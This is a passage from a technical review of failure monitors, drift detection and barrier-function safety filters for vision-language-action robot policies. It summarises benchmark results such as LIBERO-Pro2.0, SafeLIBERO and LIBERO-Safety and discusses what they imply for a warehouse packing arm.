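Experiments also show that a smaller share of a monitor's stops are right when failures are rarer. *OGAM* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks how much of the network's attention falls on the gripper and the objects named in the instruction. Reworded instructions caused OpenVLA to fail in 67 of 130 episodes and π0.5 in 11 of 130. For OpenVLA, the monitor stopped 58 of the failed episodes and three successful ones, so 95% of its stops were right. For π0.5, it stopped all 11 failed episodes and five successful ones. Its false-alarm rate was slightly lower than for OpenVLA, but only 69% of its stops were right. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates on OpenVLA held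 for a policy that fails in 5% of episodes, about half its stops would be right.

At a 5% failure rate, the detector raises 95 false alarms for every 40 failures it catches. A precision of 30% is therefore good enough only if catching a failure saves more than 2.4 times what a false alarm costs. That is plausible if someone only has to glance at a video feed after an alarm, while a missed failure leads to a returned parcel. If a better policy cuts the failure rate to 1%, catching a failure must save more than about 12 times what a false alarm costs, and the warehouse may have to raise the threshold and miss more of the remaining failures.

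## Tests of what happens to policies and monitors when conditions change

The scenes in the standard LIBERO tests closely resemble the training scenes, so a high success rate there is a poor guide to performance in a warehouse where people replace lamps, move boxes and knock cameras. Researchers have built altered versions of the benchmark to measure the difference. LIBERO-PRO (2025) changes the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. LIBERO-Plus (2026) has seven kinds of change, including camera position, light and wording, at several strengths. The newest, LIBERO-Pro2.0 (2026), has 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 that occur while it is working.

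### Which changes do the most damage

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Without changes, their success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Changes made before the episode lowered the averages to between 33.9% and 71.2%, and changes during the episode lowered them to between 35.3% and 81.8%. Success also varied widely between kinds of change, which these averages don't show. The table shows success rates for three VLA models, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

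| Change before the episode | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Delayed or re-timed control | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Camera moved or turned | 15% | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle near the arm's path | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| Destination at a different height | 17% | 36% | 32% |
| Target object moved | 36% | 73% | 73% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 43% | 79% | 78% |
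| Different light and scene colors | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Different tabletop texture | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Reworded instruction | 95% | 93% | 95% |

The most damaging change adds a fixed delay or alters how often the robot receives commands or new action chunks. A worker at the packing station wouldn't see it. Fifteen of the 17 policies then succeeded in at most 5% of attempts. X-VLA still succeeded in 72% and LingBot-VA in 87%, so the tasks remained possible. A warehouse might cause a similar change by moving the model to a slower computer or a busier network.

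A moved camera is nearly as bad. After the camera change, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that ignores the wrist camera still succeeded in 65% of attempts, compared with 15% for the version that uses both cameras. But when an object blocked the view of the target, the version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 2% of attempts, compared with 66% for the version with both. A second camera helps when something blocks the first, but it probably hurts when the two views no longer fit together as they did in training. A knocked camera is easy to detect, because a printed marker on the bench should always appear in the same place in the image.

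The order in the table depends partly on how large each change was, which *LIBERO-Pro2.0* set task by task, but other tests give a broadly similar order. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA with the kinds of change used in LIBERO-Plus. The model failed most often with a changed camera (77.5%) and least often with a changed layout (27.5%). When Jadhav and colleagues ran the small model SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus, it failed in 55% of episodes with a changed camera, 35% with a different starting pose and 14% with different light, compared with 13% with no change.

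SmolVLA also failed in 81% of episodes with LIBERO-Plus's altered instructions, whereas rewording barely affected the three models in the table. A policy that ignores its instruction will cope with any rewording, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the three models understand theirs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives examples in which policies moved almost exactly as before when the instruction consisted of meaningless tokens, and others in which they carried out the usual grasp after the target object had gone. At the packing station, a policy that ignores its instruction would pack the same item whatever the customer had ordered.

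When conditions changed during the episode, LingBot-VA had the highest average success rate, 81.8%, but it succeeded in only about 1% of attempts when the simulator put the object it was carrying back on the table, as if the gripper had dropped it. π0.5 recovered in 66%. Planning more often did not solve the problem. Across five policies and five such changes, average success was 21.6% when the arm executed each action chunk in full before planning again, 24.1% when it executed half, and 19.2% when it executed an eighth.

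A policy that handles two changes separately can still fail when they occur together. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with a tighter opening to place the object in and 92.5% with a different object color, but only 12.5% with both. Multiplying the two success rates would give about 65%. All five policies tested on this pair scored between 9% and 13%. With eight tasks, a policy that always succeeds at one and always fails at the rest scores exactly 12.5%, so the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. Other pairs had much smaller effects. A resized object and a new tabletop together reduced π0.5's success rate no more than the resized object alone.

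### Harmless and harmful drift

A warehouse needs an alarm only when a change makes the robot fail. Jadhav and colleagues tested harmless and harmful changes with SmolVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks in one simulated kitchen.

| Condition | Setting | Episodes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 12% |
| Recolored walls | blue | 15% |
| Dim light | a quarter of normal | 27% |
| Changed objects | darker | 30% |
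| Moved camera | 5 cm and 5° | 37% |
| Worn fingers | 3% of normal friction | 38% |
| Dim light and changed objects | both settings above | 53% |

The researchers adjusted the strength of each harmful change tested alone to bring the failure rate close to 40%, so the table can't be used to rank the changes by damage. It does show why looking for unusual images isn't enough. Blue walls alter much of the image, but the failure rate rose only from 12% to 15%, which could be chance. Worn fingers look the same as new ones but triple the failure rate. A detector that compares camera images with the training data would react to the walls and miss the worn fingers, at least until an object slipped.

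Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs that doesn't alter the correct answer for each input. A change to blue walls is an example, because the right way to grasp a bowl doesn't depend on the wall behind it. Wear on the robot's fingers is a different kind of change, because the same command in the same scene now has a different result.

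Many changes that the camera can see do no harm. Zhu and colleagues ran 1,400 episodes with altered conditions, and OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of them. A perfect detector of altered conditions would have raised an alarm in every episode, but only 46% of those alarms would have preceded a failure. Knowing the kind of change helped somewhat, but a failure predictor that used only this information reached an AUROC of just 0.674.

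The same change can also harm one part of a policy and not another. In Majumdar's experiment with the changing table color, a simulated robot puts a red block in a bowl, using one network to choose where to pick and another to choose where to place. The colors of the table and bowl changed slightly after each hundred of the 300 demonstrations, and the drift detector, a conformal martingale, rose sharply after the first change. Majumdar then tested the robot with a much greener table and bowl. The picking network was unaffected, because the block was still red. The placing network, trained in the usual way, did much worse, so the alarm was a useful warning for placing but a false alarm for picking.

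Majumdar's method, deceptive risk minimization, uses the drift detector to train the placing network. It applies the detector to the network's internal features and adds the result to the training loss:

L = task loss + λ × average value of the martingale

The loss is low only if the network places the block correctly and its features look the same throughout the 300 demonstrations. This pushes the network to discard the table color. The trained network also placed the block reliably on the greener table, and a drift detector that used its features would no longer raise an alarm at a harmless color change. But the demonstrations varied mainly in green and blue, and Majumdar warns that a network trained on them could still be sensitive to red. The method can protect against a large change only if the training data contains a milder version of it.

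### Prediction error as a sign of physical change

Worn fingers become apparent when a command doesn't have its usual effect. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each command, can detect this. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, had one predict the next 15 steps and compared the predictions with what happened. For a measured quantity x, such as the speed of a joint, the error at time t is

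e(t) = (1/15) Σ |x̂(t + i) − x(t + i)|, for i = 1 to 15

where x̂ is the prediction. They averaged this error over all the measured quantities and calculated a similar error for the reward, a running score of how well the robot is doing its task. The system raises an alarm when either error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and then starts to retrain itself.

The method detected several kinds of physical damage. In simulation, the researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a walking figure and slowed the motors in one leg of a four-legged robot to a third of their speed. Both robots stumbled, and the method quickly raised an alarm. It also raised one when the researchers moved a driving policy from a simulator to a real model car.

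They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun on corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error barely changed. The error for the car's rate of turning did rise clearly, but averaging it with the other errors probably hid the increase. If a robot measures 20 quantities with equal errors and one error becomes five times as large, the average rises by only 20%. Separate thresholds for each quantity would catch this, but the designer would have to set them higher to avoid more false alarms.

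None of these robots was an arm or used a VLA model. On the packing arm, a world model might predict how far the fingers will close around a mug. If they close further than predicted, the mug has probably slipped out.

### A monitor that learns after each episode

Drift can also spoil a failure detector's ranking. Jadhav and colleagues try to repair it by refitting the detector's last layer whenever an episode ends. They first train a small network on 140 episodes in normal conditions. At each call to the policy, its hidden layers turn the policy's internal activity into a list of 130 numbers, z, and its last layer multiplies them by the weights θ to give a failure score, θ·z. Once the robot is at work, the hidden layers stay fixed. After each episode, the software chooses the θ that minimizes

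Σₖ (ρ^(e − k)/nₖ) Σ_c (yₖ − θ·z_c)² + a|θ − θ̄|²

The first sum covers every episode k up to the latest one, e, and the second covers the nₖ calls in episode k. The first part favors weights whose scores match the outcomes yₖ, which are 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Dividing by nₖ prevents long episodes from counting more than short ones, and ρ, set to 0.999, slowly reduces the influence of old episodes. The last term pulls θ towards the original weights θ̄, so the detector ranks episodes much as before until it has seen enough outcomes. (A further small term keeps the calculation stable.) The software stores running totals instead of past episodes, and an update takes about four milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

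The researchers designed the method on one suite of tasks, fixed its settings and then tested it once on each of five others. The episodes ran in blocks of 60, each under one condition such as dim light or a moved camera, and the monitor received no signal when the condition changed. The AUROCs below cover episodes 21 to 60 after each change and compare failures only with successes on the same task. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from successful episodes in normal conditions, so it needs no examples of failure.

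| Test suite | Frozen monitor | Reset when a test detects drift | Updated monitor | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another version of SmolVLA | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

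Updating improved the ranking by 0.02 to 0.05 on four suites and made no clear difference on the fifth. On LIBERO-10, which the researchers had chosen as the main test, the 95% interval for the gain just reaches zero. A variant that started from a fit to the normal episodes and had no pull towards the original weights did slightly better on four of the five suites. The results therefore support updating in general more than this exact formula.

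Resetting the monitor was worse than leaving it unchanged on every suite. Resetting meant training a new network on recent episodes only, which discarded most of what the old one had learned. In a separate check, returning the updated monitor's last layer to its original weights at the exact moment of each change lowered its AUROC by 0.020 to 0.094, so outcomes from before a change evidently remain useful after it.

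The evidence from real robots comes from 434 recorded runs of low-cost SO-101 arms. The researchers fed the recorded images back through the policy that had controlled each run to recover its internal activity. They used only tasks in which the recomputed actions closely matched the recorded ones. They trained each monitor on ten runs of one task and set its threshold using five more. After the remaining runs of that task, the recordings switched without notice to a second task or another version of the policy. The full reset in the table had the advantage of being given the time of the switch.

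| VLA model | Runs | Frozen monitor | Full reset at the switch | Updated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average of the four | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated and frozen monitors both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. The updated monitor's average of 0.656 is still modest, since it gives a successful run a higher score than a failed one in about one pair out of three. The frozen monitor is also a weak baseline because it was trained on ten runs. With π0, it scored 0.58 both before and after the switch, so the updates there improved a monitor that was already poor before the switch. A warehouse normally knows when it installs a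 new policy and could reset the monitor then, so the full reset is a fairer comparison. The updated monitor's advantage over the full reset is only about 0.04.

### The costs of updating

Updating the monitor makes its ranking worse when conditions have not changed. With few outcomes to learn from, the updates mostly add noise. On the first task with the real arms, the updated monitor scored 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for the probe from *SAFE*. In simulation, updating lowered the score by at most 0.038 before any change in conditions.

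False alarms stayed near the 10% target in simulation except when the light and the objects changed together, when they rose to between 19% and 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for the frozen monitor. This is probably because the threshold moves only after successful episodes. In one suite, 77% of episodes failed under this combined change, so a block of 60 contained only about 14 successes. On the suite used for design, moving the threshold after every episode reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor then caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%. The real runs, with five calibration runs each, provide no evidence about false alarms at the 10% target.

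The method also requires a record of how each episode ended. A simulator checks this automatically, but at the packing station somebody has to open the box, or a scale or second camera has to check its contents. When the researchers reversed a fifth of the recorded outcomes, the AUROC fell by 0.036 on the real runs and by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation. Deleting half of the outcomes made little difference in most of the simulated suites but lowered the AUROC by 0.060 on the real runs, where outcomes were scarcer.

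Stopping the robot at every alarm also prevents anyone from seeing how the episode would have ended. In simulation, letting a random half of the episodes with alarms continue was enough to keep the loss below 0.02. A warehouse could do this if the worst likely result is a wrongly packed charger, but not if the alarm might mean the arm is about to hit someone.

### Preparing the monitor in advance

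Designers can train a monitor in advance on changes they expect, rather than have it learn from drift as it happens. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) varies ordinary tasks without changing the goal, for example by adding a soft toy to the table or having ChatGPT reword the instruction. It runs the policy again under each variation, then uses the new episodes both to train a *SAFE* probe and to set the probe's threshold.

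They tested the result under further changes, including clutter, different light and new objects on a real Franka arm. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of alarms that are right, P, with the share of failures caught, R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

| Policy and test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
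| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row. But with π0 on the real arm, a detector that raised an alarm in every episode would have had an F1 of 0.73, higher than either. Constant alarms get a high F1 when failures are common, and 0.73 implies that about 58% of those episodes failed. The reported figures are also averages over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, most of which no warehouse would accept. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report AUROCs, but their calculation gives constant alarms a score of 0 instead of 0.5, so these can't be compared with other detectors' AUROCs.

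A probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on real episodes, worked better than one trained and calibrated on a small set of real episodes. This may be the most useful result for a company with few robots. The researchers caution that the probe may still fail under changes unlike those they prepared for, and that the added episodes do not restore the conformal guarantee.

VLA-Scope tries to identify the change in conditions before estimating the risk of failure. One classifier uses the first image and the instruction to detect whether conditions have changed, and another uses them to classify the change as one of seven types. If conditions have changed, a third model estimates the risk of failure during the episode from the type of change, 14 measures of the robot's commands and a summary of the network's activity. Zhu and colleagues tested the system on tasks it had not trained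 on, but with the same seven types of change.

The first classifier separated altered from normal conditions with an AUROC of 0.945, and the second identified the kind of change correctly 91% of the time. The AUROC for predicting failure was 0.685 after ten actions and 0.850 after 60, compared with 0.806 for SAFE-MLP. No episode had ended by then, so elapsed time can't explain these results. The system performed less well as a live alarm because, by the 60th action, its risk estimate had passed 50% at least once in 84% of the episodes that failed but also in 51% of those that succeeded.

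The first classifier mistook 216 of the 1,400 altered episodes for normal ones. Those episodes would have received no risk estimate, and 45 of them failed. Episodes in normal conditions don't get an estimate either, yet OpenVLA failed in 18% of the 500 unaltered episodes that Rajaprakash and colleagues recorded on the same ten tasks. And because the system checks for a change only at the start of each episode, it would not detect a lamp going out halfway through.

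FARM, a method that Pei and colleagues published in September 2026, falls between preparation and continual updating. Jadhav and colleagues say that FARM, like their own method, takes failure signals from inside a fixed world model and adapts only the last layer, but that it fits this layer in one batch to labeled episodes from the new conditions.

A monitor prepared in advance can help from the first episode after a change, if its designers foresaw that change. A monitor that learns from outcomes doesn't need this foresight, but on the real arms it brought no gain in the first ten runs. A warehouse could use both by training a probe on likely changes and then refitting its last layer during deployment. Jadhav and colleagues tried refitting the last layer of an ordinary SAFE probe, which raised the AUROC by 0.079 on the real runs but gave mixed results in simulation.

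### Changes that the tests leave out

Most of these tests alter what the robot sees or is told. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* never varies mass, friction or stiffness, and neither SAFECAST nor VLA-Scope trains on worn parts. Jadhav and colleagues simulated wear by reducing finger friction or scaling down every movement, but each change began at full strength and stayed constant for 60 episodes, whereas real gripper pads wear down over thousands of orders. A slow change gives an updating monitor more time to learn, but it is also harder to detect with a drift test, especially one that compares each week with the week before.

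Recorded runs can't show how an alarm would change what happens next. If an alarm brings a worker to the bench, the worker may move the mug, block the camera or press the stop button, and the images that follow will differ from those in the recording. The SO-101 recordings also contain only one kind of drift, a switch to another task or policy version.

The tests don't measure how often each change occurs in actual use, either. A camera knocked out of position may ruin nearly every order until someone notices, but if that happens once a year, new packaging every week could cause more failures in total. To compare the two, a warehouse would have to log when each change occurred and how many orders failed before someone fixed the problem.

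## Tests of filters and gates that alter or block actions

A safety filter based on a barrier function requires the hazard's position, but a VLA model outputs movements, not object positions. The filter's designers must therefore estimate these positions from camera images, and their methods differ a great deal.

### From camera image to corrected command

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, tested AEGIS, which adds a separate geometric layer between the policy and the arm. At the start of an episode, AEGIS goes through four steps:

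1. A vision-language model receives the camera image and the instruction, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth cameras measure the distance to each pixel in the box, which turns the pixels into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the fifth of the points farthest from the center, to remove strays, and keeps the largest cluster.
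4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.

AEGIS then corrects each command as the arm moves. It places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, defines h as the distance from that plane to the carton's ellipsoid, and turns the plane to make h as large as possible. Like the barrier filter described earlier, it picks the command nearest to the policy's own that satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh, with γ set to 10 per second. This lets the gripper approach at up to 0.2 metres per second when the gap is two centimetres. If commands run from −1 to 1, that is also the simulated gripper's top speed, so the filter changes nothing until the gap is smaller than two centimetres. Each correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

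Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO to test the filter. It adds an obstacle to 16 LIBERO tasks, either beside the target or in the arm's path. They ran π0.5 for 1,600 episodes, which continued after any collision.

| Task suite | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, AEGIS | Success, no filter | Success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86% | 32% | 59% | 69% |
| Goal | 80% | 24% | 60% | 83% |
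| Object | 82% | 29% | 58% | 73% |
| Long | 84% | 40% | 54% | 46% |
| Average | 83% | 31% | 58% | 68% |

The AEGIS filter raised the success rate on three of the four suites, even though it restricts the arm, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. On the long tasks, success fell by eight points. Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a real Franka arm. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and AEGIS steered around them, but they show these results in a video and give no counts.

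### Obstacles that move

The vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, so AEGIS locates the hazard only once. If someone then moves the carton, the filter still treats its old position as the hazard. The KNOWS filter, from *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by identifying which object the policy is reaching for and treating every other object as an obstacle.

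KNOWS identifies the target from the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the image contributes to the next action. Park, Zhang and colleagues found that one of π0.5's attention heads concentrates on the object that the arm is about to grasp, or on the destination once the arm is carrying something. KNOWS adds up the attention on each object over several recent frames and divides it by the object's area in the image. If a bowl covers 400 pixels and receives 20% of the attention, while a cabinet covers 4,000 pixels and receives 40%, the bowl has five times the attention density and counts as the target. When no object has a clearly higher density than the others, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle.

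A fast segmentation model updates the objects' positions 20 times a second, but the ellipsoids keep their initial shapes. The whole process takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. If no command satisfies every constraint, the arm stops.

The researchers compared KNOWS with a filter that imitates AEGIS but takes the obstacle's starting position from the simulator and never updates it. They also added obstacles that slide across the scene for 1.5 seconds. These are averages over the four suites:

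| Obstacle | Filter | Collisions | Success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the target | none | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| Beside the target | fixed position | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| Beside the target | KNOWS | 24% | 68% | 60% |
| Across the path | none | 77% | 58% | 20% |
| Across the path | fixed position | 24% | 68% | 56% |
| Across the path | KNOWS | 31% | 71% | 54% |
| Moving | none | 76% | 69% | 21% |
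| Moving | fixed position | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS does slightly worse than a fixed filter that starts with their exact positions. When the obstacles move, the fixed filter is almost useless, while KNOWS works about as well as before.

The drawback is that KNOWS depends on the network it is supposed to check. In 80 episodes, the density of attention on the target early in the episode predicted success with an AUROC of 0.89. This density could serve as a failure detector that takes little compute, but the result also means the attention tends to be less informative when the policy is about to fail. If the policy mistook a worker's hand for the mug, KNOWS could remove the hand from its list of obstacles just as the gripper closed on it.

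### Guarding the forearm

AEGIS and KNOWS guard only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a bottle off the table. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids, one each for the gripper and wrist and three along the forearm. The policy commands only the gripper's velocity u, so the filter has to predict how each of the other parts will move:

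velocity of part k = J_k J⁺ u

J⁺ converts the gripper's velocity into joint speeds, and J_k converts those speeds into the movement of part k. The prediction is approximate because a seven-joint arm can produce the same gripper movement in more than one way.

The filter finds the hazard at the start as AEGIS does, then follows it by tracking small patches of pixels from image to image. Every quarter of a second, it shifts the hazard's ellipsoid by the distance the patches have moved. This takes less than a hundredth of the time a new detection would.

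Agarwal tested the filter with π0.5 in six conditions, running 624 episodes in each. The hazard was stationary in one condition and moved at five centimetres a second in the other five. An episode counts as a disturbance if anything shifts the hazard by more than a millimetre from its scripted position. OSCBF is a filter that acts on motor torques and models the robot as a set of spheres.

| Filter | Hazard disturbed | Robot touched hazard | Success | Success without disturbance |
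|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 54% | 63% | 29% |
| OSCBF | 49% | 32% | 65% | 42% |
| AEGIS | 36% | 24% | 63% | 45% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27% | 13% | 61% | 50% |

The reduction in disturbances compared with AEGIS is statistically significant, but the increase in successes without a disturbance is not. On the original SafeLIBERO scenes, Agarwal measured a collision rate of 30.8% for AEGIS, almost exactly the rate Hu and colleagues reported, even though Agarwal used a different model to name the hazards.

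Agarwal also ran 32 episodes on a small SO-101 arm while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. The arm completed 13 placements without the filter and 11 with it.

The simulated hazard moves at five centimetres per second, much slower than the 1.6 metres per second that the standards assume for a person's hand. Between two updates of its position, the hazard moves just over a centimetre, whereas a hand at the assumed speed would travel 40 centimetres. These filters may protect objects such as glassware, but workers still need a certified stop.

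### Why collisions remain

If the barrier proof is correct, a filtered arm should never hit anything, yet these arms did so in roughly a quarter of episodes. Hu and colleagues blame the perception steps and the unguarded parts of the arm. Agarwal's tests on the stationary SafeLIBERO hazards separate the two causes. The table shows how often the hazard was disturbed, compared with 83% without a filter:

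| Parts guarded | Hazard located from images | Exact shape and position |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31% | 22% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25% | 14% |

Knowing the hazard's exact position lowered the collision rate by about ten percentage points, and guarding more of the arm lowered it by six or seven. Perception error is therefore an important cause of the remaining collisions, but not the only one. Even with exact positions and five ellipsoids guarding the arm, the robot disturbed the hazard in one episode in seven.

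Several of the proof's other assumptions also fail in these tests. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, the forearm's movement is only predicted, and the arm holds each command for a twentieth of a second. When no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command, whereas KNOWS stops the arm. Stopping seems better near a person because a stationary arm hits less hard, although it can't get out of the way.

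Some of the remaining disturbances may not involve the arm. In the moving-hazard tests with Agarwal's filter on, the simulator recorded contact between robot and hazard in only 48% of the episodes that counted as disturbances. The ellipsoids cover parts of the robot but not the object in its gripper, so a carried box can knock over a glass without violating any constraint. In the stationary scenes, the median displacement of a disturbed hazard fell from 148 millimetres without the filter to 33 with it.

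In an episode that Hu and colleagues plotted, h fell as the gripper approached the obstacle but never reached zero, which means the two ellipsoids stayed apart. This supports the part of the proof that concerns the calculation. But the proof also requires the hazard's ellipsoid to enclose the whole hazard, and an ellipsoid fitted after discarding a fifth of the points may leave out a part such as the neck of a bottle.

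Small errors in the ellipsoid's position do little damage. When Agarwal deliberately shifted it by 25 millimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 millimetres it kept 73%. The typical error from the cameras was 21 millimetres. Naming the wrong object is worse, because the filter then guards a different object. This happened in six of 624 episodes, when the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name. The barrier calculation would look normal in such an episode, so nobody could detect the mistake from a log of h.

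### Training the policy to avoid hazards

Developers can also teach the policy itself to avoid obstacles. LIBERO-Safety, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, tests how well this works. It has 75 tasks in five suites, four about movement and one about unsafe instructions, each with three levels of difficulty. A motion planner generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for the two easier levels of the movement suites, and the researchers trained eight VLA models on them. In the tests, any safety violation ends the episode and counts as a failure. These are the success rates of two of the models:

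| Suite | New at the hardest level | π0.5, easiest | π0.5, hardest | OpenVLA-OFT, easiest | OpenVLA-OFT, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | object orientations | 79% | 35% | 50% | 1% |
| Working with a simulated person | wording of instructions | 85% | 83% | 68% | 69% |
| Avoiding objects on a table | shapes of obstacles | 58% | 57% | 65% | 40% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | hand poses and held objects | 55% | 51% | 61% | 43% |

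Safe training data greatly reduced collisions. π0.5 collided in 60% of episodes after training on demonstrations without obstacles, and in 10% of episodes on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks after the full training. On those tasks it succeeded in only 51% of episodes, and in about 39% it neither collided nor finished. Cui and colleagues describe arms that hesitated until time ran out, moved into positions they could not get out of, or picked up the wrong object. A planner given exact information about the scene succeeded in 87% of episodes and never collided, so most of the tasks were feasible.

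Collision avoidance learned from data also weakens when the scene changes. On the easiest table tasks, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of episodes, and moving the objects to new positions raised this to 6.3%.

### Correcting a whole chunk

The three filters above correct one command at a time. Cui and colleagues argue that this can make the arm jerk, because a VLA model plans its commands as a sequence and a correction to one command ignores the rest. Their own filter adjusts all H commands in a chunk together, by choosing the commands u(k) that minimize

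Σ |u(k) − u₀(k)|² + λ Σ |u(k) − u(k − 1)|² + ρ Σ ξ(k)

The first term keeps the new commands close to the policy's commands u₀(k), and the second penalizes sudden changes between one command and the next. The barrier condition applies at every step of the predicted movement:

h(k + 1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(k) − ξ(k), with ξ(k) ≥ 0

Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. If γ is 0.1 and the arm starts 20 centimetres outside the margin, it must still be at least 18 centimetres outside after one step and 16.2 after two. The slack ξ(k) lets the filter break this rule, with a penalty weighted by ρ, so that the problem always has a solution. However, the filter then no longer guarantees that the arm stays outside the margin, because the optimal solution may enter it.

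The researchers tested the filter on a real arm controlled by π0. The task was to move a blue bowl to a white plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and finished the task when the filter was on. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no collision rate. The filter also runs only when the policy produces a new chunk of actions, so it can't react to a hand that enters the scene while the arm is partway through a chunk.

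*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier constraint even earlier, while the flow-matching model is still turning noise into a chunk of actions. On SafeLIBERO, the policy avoided collisions in 83% of episodes and completed the task in 82%, better than a filter that corrects single actions.

### Corrections that confuse the policy

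When a filter pushes the arm off its planned path, the policy has to continue from wherever the arm ends up. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the gripper to heights that rarely occurred in the training data, after which the policy sometimes moved erratically and failed to reach the target. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter, and in 22% with a filter that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

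Huang, Chang and colleagues studied this effect on a real Franka arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter followed AEGIS's design. Each policy was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more that differ by table row. Each figure is the share of 20 attempts in which the robot completed the task.

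| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | no | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct paths | yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around an obstacle | yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the robot collided in every attempt, even when it completed the task. With the filter, it never collided in these tests, but π0.5 almost never finished. Adding demonstrations that reached the same goal by different routes, such as curves and detours to the left or right, helped π0.5 finish more often, even if no obstacle had blocked the demonstrator's path. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the two kinds of varied data still gave π0.5 success rates of 50% and 60% on the sponge task.

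Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof. Let D₀ be the distance between the states in the ordinary demonstrations and the states that the filtered robot visits, and let D₁ be the same distance for the varied demonstrations. If a share β of the data is varied, the distance for the mixture is at most

(1 − β) D₀ + β D₁

Adding varied demonstrations therefore brings the data closer to what the robot will encounter if D₁ is smaller than D₀. With 150 varied demonstrations out of 200, β is 0.75. The proof concerns only which states the data covers, not whether the policy will succeed in them.

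The two π0.5 policies trained on varied data still needed the filter. When the researchers turned it off, the policies avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of attempts on the sponge task, and in 50% and 35% of attempts with unfamiliar obstacles.

The filter had no collisions in 240 attempts here, compared with a 31% collision rate for AEGIS in simulation. The real scenes were simpler, with two tasks and one stationary obstacle, and the simulated tests count even a one-millimetre shift as a collision. The result shows that the method can work when the cameras see the hazard clearly, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform with a tote full of overlapping goods.

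### Hazards that are hard to describe as shapes

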